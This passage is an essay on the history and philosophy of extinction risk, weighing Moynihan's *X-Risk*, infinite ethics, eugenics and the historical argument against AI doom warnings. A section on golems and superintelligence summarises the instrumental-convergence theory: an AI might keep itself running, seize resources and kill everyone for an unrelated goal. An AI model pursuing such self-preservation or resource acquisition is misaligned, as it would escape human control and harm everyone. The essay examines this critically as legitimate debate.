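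He traced the mistake to Kant, who objected to harming animals only because it might degrade the people who did it. Moynihan now called this "kind of a ridiculous view". He had been reading the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, and had come to think that people discover what is valuable instead of creating it. Toby Ord had also stressed to him the distinction between moral patients, whose lives matter morally, and moral agents, who can act for moral reasons. Moynihan said that a world with animals but no people would still contain value, but nobody there would be trying to increase it.

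This revision removes premises 2 and 3. If an animal's life can go well or badly with nobody to judge it, values don't end when reasoning ends. The revision also partly answers Maheshwari's worry about non-rational life, because animals now count for their own sake.

The remaining argument is that nature produces good and bad blindly, that only moral agents can deliberately produce more of the good, and that human extinction would leave everything to chance. This makes extinction a loss only if humans are likely to do more good than harm, and Moynihan is hopeful that they are. A reader thinking of factory farms could accept everything he says about nature and still expect animals to be better off without people.

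### If the universe is infinite

Moving from Kant towards Sidgwick also opens Moynihan's argument to a modern version of invariable value, the old belief that nothing can change the total good in the universe. Unlike a duty to respect persons, a duty to increase the amount of good depends on the total. That total may be infinite, in which case adding good would not make it larger.

Bostrom sets out the problem in his paper *Infinite Ethics*. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many inhabited planets, each with one unit of good. The total good is infinite, and it stays the same if one planet is destroyed, because infinitely many remain. If there are also infinitely many planets full of misery, the total becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. In both cases, saving a life or a planet doesn't improve the total. Bostrom calls the result "infinitarian paralysis", since someone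 who ranks acts by the total good in the universe would have no reason to prefer any act to any other.

Moynihan compares this to the cosmic nonchalance of earlier centuries, and he mentions other philosophers who have found similar trouble. Quentin Smith, for instance, argued that if a corpse has any value, being dead for ever is worth infinitely more than being alive. If each year as a corpse had a billionth of the value of a year of life, the corpse would overtake an eighty-year life after eighty billion years. Wiblin noted that, unlike in the older belief, most of a modern infinite universe would be barren. That makes it less cheerful than the universe of Fontenelle or Pope, but infinitely many planets could still be inhabited, even if they were a tiny fraction of the total.

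Moynihan replied that even if the universe is infinite, the part people can affect is almost certainly finite, because nothing travels faster than light. He added that anything as complicated as human civilisation is unlikely to happen twice in a region that small.

This is a good reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't solve Bostrom's problem as it stands. The paralysis arises because people can make only a finite difference to an infinite total. To escape it, Moynihan has to rank acts by the difference they make within reach instead of by the total. That is reasonable, because the survival of an identical child in another galaxy doesn't help a child who drowns here.

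The escape is incomplete because the physics could be wrong, as Moynihan admits. If an act has any chance of producing infinite good, its expected value is infinite. An act with a 2% chance of infinite good is then no better than one with a 1% chance, which is absurd. He needs a rule for setting such chances aside, and nobody has found one that everyone accepts.

### The missing history of eugenics

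Tyler Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, raised a different objection. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Harper (2021) says that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of *X-Risk*. Eugenics, a term Francis Galton coined in 1883, was the movement to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. Harper calls the omission "obviously intentional" and argues that the eugenicists were preoccupied with human extinction.

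Much of his evidence concerns people Moynihan admires. The book describes J.B.S. Haldane as taking on the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", and presents his idea of growing embryos outside the womb as a forerunner of radical feminism. It doesn't mention that Haldane saw the technique as a tool of eugenics. In *Daedalus*, which grew out of a 1923 lecture, he wrote that without it civilisation would have collapsed because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Julian Huxley, another biologist, said in 1936 that humanity would "gradually destroy itself" unless it adopted eugenics. The novelist Olaf Stapledon placed hopes in eugenics and also warned that an accident might wipe people out.

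Harper also thinks Moynihan wants to rehabilitate such ideas under another name. Near its end, *X-Risk* says that the way to maturity over extinction is "the path of bioenhancement" and "we must leave Earth and our evolutionary past behind".

The evidence about Huxley is solid. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, by Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, describes a 1927 letter in which he and four other scientists urged geneticists to join the Eugenics Society. Haldane's case is more complicated. The paper also reports that he helped to found a eugenics society at Oxford in 1914, but later attacked eugenicists for opposing help to poor children and said that science justified many American eugenic practices about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. He objected to a eugenics that served the rich but did not reject eugenics altogether. The sentence from *Daedalus* also needs context,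 because Haldane gives it to an imaginary student writing in 2073.

Several of the other people Harper quotes feared the decay of civilisation or of a "race", which isn't human extinction in Moynihan's sense. But a permanent decline in human abilities would count as an existential risk, and Moynihan says that the Victorians worried more about degeneration than about dying out. Eugenics was the main remedy people proposed for degeneration, so it is strange that he leaves it out.

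Harper qualifies his criticism. He had met Moynihan and found him thoughtful and modest, and he calls the aim of preventing extinction laudable. He rejects as hyperbolic Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy has all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. He also points out that Haldane was an anti-imperialist and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. He demands that any history which enlists these men deal with what they believed. *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, similarly objects that William MacAskill's account of population ethics passes over the field's early ties to eugenics.

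Moynihan seems not to have published a reply. The closest is his earlier remark to Anti-Apocalyptus that Enlightenment thinkers often extended their universal ideals only to some groups, with "tragic and criminal consequences", but that this is no argument against the ideals. *noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone else, responded to the wave of criticism that included Harper's review. It accepts as indisputable that efforts to prevent existential risks have racist and eugenic precedents, but calls it "farcical" to equate eugenics with transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance human beings. The two are different, since a person can choose an enhancement for herself, while eugenicists wanted to decide which other people should have children. They are also related, because Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism".

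The omission doesn't affect Moynihan's dating of the early part of the story, because d'Holbach and Mary Shelley died before Galton coined the word "eugenics". It does count against a later date. Moynihan told Wiblin that people have only recently connected how much good the future could hold with how easily humanity could lose it. The philosopher F.C.S. Schiller had already connected them in 1924, in a book recommending eugenics, when he called humanity's future "precarious" because people might use their knowledge either to improve or to ruin themselves.

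The omission most weakens Moynihan's account of progress. He treats concern for humanity's survival as a sign of growing maturity. When Wiblin observed that grand visions of the future have often accompanied atrocities, Moynihan pointed to an old confidence that progress was inevitable. That explanation doesn't fit the eugenicists, who feared that humanity would decline unless somebody acted. Their fear was close to the attitude he calls mature, and it led some of them to support sterilising people they considered unfit. The United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927, though the British Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931.

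This shows that the duty to prevent extinction needs limits on what people may do to fulfil it, though it doesn't make preventing extinction wrong, since bad people have believed in many real duties. Kant's moral philosophy has one such limit, the rule against treating another person merely as a means, which compulsory sterilisation for the good of the species plainly breaks. A utilitarian like Sidgwick has to weigh the harm to the victims against the expected benefit to everyone who might ever live, and the larger the future somebody imagines, the easier it becomes to justify the harm.

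## What the history does and does not show about AI risk

Some critics argue that warnings about artificial intelligence deserve little weight because people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and it has not happened. Moynihan and Rob Wiblin discussed this argument in their 2021 interview, and several writers revived it in 2026, after AI researchers said publicly that their work could kill everyone.

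### The argument from false alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) applies the argument to the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. Shortly after the Second, H.G. Wells declared that the end of life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller says that alarmists later worried about Japan, China and terrorism, and "were left with AI" when those fears subsided.

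Others have similar lists. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes pollution, overpopulation and global warming. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine.

Records like these are a reason to start out sceptical. Someone who knew only that people were predicting disaster from AI should expect them to be wrong. But how confident that person should be depends on which cases the record includes, and most of Mueller's examples are predictions of war, not extinction. Darwin thought species usually died out because they met a better-adapted competitor, and a list of such species would make AI look much more dangerous. Each list compares AI with its examples on the basis of one shared feature.

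Nobody would survive to record an extinction warning that came true, so every such warning that people can look back on was also a false alarm, however high the risk had been. Mueller's war predictions are better evidence in this respect, since even a terrible war would probably have left survivors to record it.

Mueller argues that events could prove Morgenthau wrong because he expressed no doubt, whereas people who put the risk from AI at 10% can say they were "90 percent right" if humanity survives the decade. Survival would indeed be only weak evidence against their estimate. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero. Survival has a probability of 0.9 if the risk is 10% and 1 if it is zero, so a safe decade would lower the probability that the risk is 10% from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

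A long run of safe outcomes is stronger evidence than a single one. If twenty independent dangers each had a 10% chance of causing disaster, all twenty would pass harmlessly only about 12% of the time. So if twenty warnings that each put the risk at 10% came to nothing, their estimates were probably too high on average. The twenty-first warning could still be accurate, and somebody would have to examine the reasons for it to find out.

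Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that human society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". This fits badly with the rest of his argument. People usually decide to restrain something because they were warned about it, so some of the alarms he discusses may look false partly because people listened.

### Sceptics who argue on other grounds

Two other prominent sceptics rely less on old prophecies. Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Their record is more relevant to AI than that of H.G. Wells. But it matters which way they erred, because a researcher who underestimated progress would also have a bad record.

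A few weeks later, Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities. He thinks AI companies have set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and encouraging the public to treat their staff as the only experts. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, adds that scare stories attract investment. These arguments may explain well why people believe the warnings, but a company can profit from a true warning. The financial motive also seems a poor fit for some of the people involved. Jacob Coxon, whose warning started the 2026 debate, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

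The psychologist Steven Pinker has used the historical argument, but it isn't his main one. The introduction to an older essay by Pinker credits him with a list of scares running from Pandora and Faust to the Y2K bug. It also quotes his argument that stories about AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that humans want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that an intelligent machine need not share that desire. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) returns to the subject under the headings of intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality. If he is right about intelligence, his argument undermines the warnings whether or not people in the past feared the end of the world.

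### Whether modern warnings are a different kind of belief

Moynihan's first answer to the historical argument is to distinguish apocalypse, which gives the end a purpose, from extinction, which has none. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates AI researchers' warnings with the Book of Revelation. It doesn't answer Mueller, whose examples of failed prophets are mostly modern people who made secular predictions.

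Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that the physicist Lord Kelvin expected the earth to remain habitable for another 6 million years, because Kelvin thought the sun was cooling. After Arthur Eddington suggested that nuclear fusion powers the sun, estimates rose to a trillion years, more than 160,000 times as long.

Wiblin asked what such failures imply for predictions today. Moynihan replied that the old forecasts were mostly throwaway remarks in otherwise sober scientific papers, so nobody bothered to correct them, whereas researchers now make extinction their main subject and criticise one another's estimates. His explanation doesn't cover the best examples, since Buffon did experiments to find out how fast the earth was cooling and Kelvin's estimate was serious physics. Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about fusion, and colleagues who didn't know about it either could not have corrected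 that mistake.

Criticism also works best when events show who was right. A forecast of human extinction can never be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to check it, but forecasts of AI progress can be. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Pinker discusses, treated 2027 as the most likely year for its crisis, so readers will soon be able to check that date.

Experts have made errors just as large in the other direction. In 1927 J.B.S. Haldane guessed that people would take 8 million years to reach the moon, but they took 42 years. He also thought it very unlikely that anyone would harness atomic energy, not long before the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Moynihan considers the record of predictions about AI so bad that it is better to be cautious, while Wiblin would spread his probability estimates over a wide range of dates, and neither view supports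 dismissing the risk.

A belief can also be modern in content and still meet an old need. *The AI Apocalypse*, published by the Social Science Research Council, finds a traditional sequence in stories of AI doom: disillusionment with the present world, a prophecy that calls on listeners to prepare, a time of trials, and finally a crisis in which humanity's survival is at stake. Moynihan admits that people tend to think they live in the most important time, and he mentions a fifteenth-century chronicle of world history that left its readers four blank pages for everything still to come.

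Some people may worry about AI for the same reasons that others once joined sects. That resemblance is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it can't replace the check, because a hurricane warning also contains a prophecy, a call to prepare and a time of trials.

### Golems and superintelligence

The fear of inventions that get out of control is old, as Wiblin conceded. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, goes back in some form to a Greek satire of about AD 150. The writer Michael Shermer concludes that fears about AI go further than the stories of the golem or Frankenstein's monster but are still variations on one of the oldest myths in history.

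Moynihan answers with the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's theory that ideas spread best when they break exactly one common-sense assumption, as a talking tree does. Ordinary ideas are dull, and ideas that break many assumptions are hard to grasp and remember. A golem, a figure that turns on the person who brought it to life, is the kind of idea that spreads easily. Moynihan says that the theory of superintelligence breaks many more assumptions, and that people had to work much harder to arrive at it.

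*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) summarises that theory without endorsing it. An AI that could improve itself might become far more capable than any human. Keeping itself running, becoming more intelligent and acquiring more resources would help it achieve almost any final goal, a claim philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. Such a system might kill everyone in pursuit of a goal that had nothing to do with people, even without the urge to dominate that Pinker rightly says machines may lack.

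The old stories don't divide as neatly as Moynihan suggests. According to the Taipei Times (2023), most golems in folk tales served humanity, and a more destructive version circulated in Prague only in the early nineteenth century. The enchanted broom keeps doing what its master told it to do and never turns on him, so it is closer to the modern theory of AI risk than Frankenstein's monster is.

Boyer's theory concerns which ideas spread, not which are true. Lyell's belief that iguanodons would return was false, even though it was counterintuitive and came out of long scientific work. The theory of superintelligence was hard to arrive at, which is some evidence that it isn't just the golem legend retold, but no evidence that a superintelligence would behave as the theory predicts.

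Wiblin's own answer is better. He said that an old fear may reflect a recurring bias or a sound lesson, such as not to meddle with forces one doesn't understand. The age of the story can't settle which, so people have to examine the case for each danger directly. He didn't quite keep to this, because he also suggested that the apprentice's story could instead be a reason for concern. But the satirist who wrote it in the second century knew nothing about AI, so the story is no more evidence that AI is dangerous than Morgenthau's mistake is evidence that it is safe.

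Geology shows what can happen when people judge a danger by who warns of it. In the mid-twentieth century Immanuel Velikovsky tried to explain human history by massive cosmic disasters, and scientists thought him a crank. Moynihan says that people like him helped to discredit talk of catastrophes, and that the palaeontologist David Raup described how colleagues would laugh at anyone who brought them up. Although Velikovsky was wrong, an asteroid had struck the earth. Scientists changed their minds when the Alvarezes found iridium. The fact that earlier scientists had been too dismissive would not have been a good enough reason by itself.

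### A widespread mood

Our World in Data reported a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Few of them are likely to have studied instrumental convergence, so their concern probably rests on a simpler idea, closer to the golem story. The poll is therefore not evidence for or against the theory of instrumental convergence.

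Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, treats fear of AI as part of the current "existential mood", the general sense of how precarious humanity is. Mueller sees alarmists moving from one fear to the next, but Torres thinks the global predicament has been getting worse since about 2017. Torres is also sceptical of the usual arguments that superintelligence will kill everyone, so a person can share the mood without accepting those arguments.

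People can base a mood on the best science of their day and still be mistaken. In 1903 Bertrand Russell lamented that everything people had achieved was destined to perish "in the vast death of the solar system". He was right that the sun will not last for ever, but physicists of his time thought it would stop shining far sooner than it will.

### Probabilities for something that has never happened

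Some people object to assigning any probability to an unprecedented event. When Wiblin mentioned estimates that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, critics often told him that the number was meaningless because there had never been a nuclear war.

They assumed that a probability is a frequency, the share of trials in which something happens. On the other main view, it is a degree of confidence. Someone who applies for a particular job only once can still sensibly think she has a 30% chance of getting it.

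Degrees of confidence still have to fit the evidence, even for an event that has never happened. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1% since 1945, the probability of getting through eighty years without one would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. If it had been 10%, the probability would be about 1 in 4,600. So the evidence favours the lower number.

Moynihan says that both views of probability existed from the start, but that scientists long dismissed degrees of confidence as unscientific. They neglected Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising such degrees given new evidence, until its successes after the Second World War made it too useful to ignore. He thinks the main purpose of assigning probabilities to unprecedented events is to compare the sizes of different risks.

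This is a good answer to someone who says that no estimate of AI risk could mean anything, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is right. Toby Ord puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has said between 1 in 5 and 1 in 3, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said more than 10% within a decade. These figures cover somewhat different events and periods, but the gap is still enormous. Ord's odds are 1 to 9, while Yudkowsky's are at least 19 to 1, which is more than 170 times higher.

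Lalande could work out his comet odds from the sizes of the earth and its orbit. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI, so estimates of its risk depend heavily on judgment. That is equally true of estimates near zero, so people who are confident that AI poses no threat also need to give reasons for their estimates.

### Whether a rational successor would be enough

The estimates also depend on what counts as human extinction. Torres (2025) points out that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone and survived would count as humanity, so humanity would not be extinct. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also count non-biological descendants as human, provided that their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive even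 if one of them hopes machines will replace *Homo sapiens*.

Maheshwari raised this problem in her review of *X-Risk* when she asked whether humanity's long-term potential would survive if an AI that was "superrational", and not just superintelligent, replaced human life. The difference matters to a Kantian because a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being able to ask whether they were right. Kant thought morality binds every being that can ask this and act on the answer, and he explicitly did not limit it to humans.

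Moynihan's Kantian argument gives no reason to prefer human reasoners to artificial ones. If a superrational AI could govern itself by moral reasons, values would still exist after the last human died, and the duty to preserve reason would be fulfilled. Kant's rule that people are ends in themselves would still forbid killing anyone to bring this about. But if people freely decided to have no more children and let such AIs succeed them, they would not violate the duty to preserve reason.

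This result is awkward for an argument about why human extinction matters, because much of what people would miss is more particular to humans than reason is. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, mentions singing, dancing, friendships, family celebrations and jokes. A superrational AI might have no use for any of these.

On Moynihan's later, more utilitarian view, the answer is different because feelings matter as well as reasoning. If the AI felt nothing, it could still look after animals, but its own life would contain nothing good. If its life were happy, Sidgwick's impartial standard would give no reason to mind that it wasn't human. Torres, who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, would want to know how the humans had disappeared.

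On either of Moynihan's views, somebody would have to establish what the AI was like before handing the world over to it. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, or whether it acts for moral reasons or only imitates people who do. His argument from option value is especially strong here, because no human would be left to correct a mistake about the machines.
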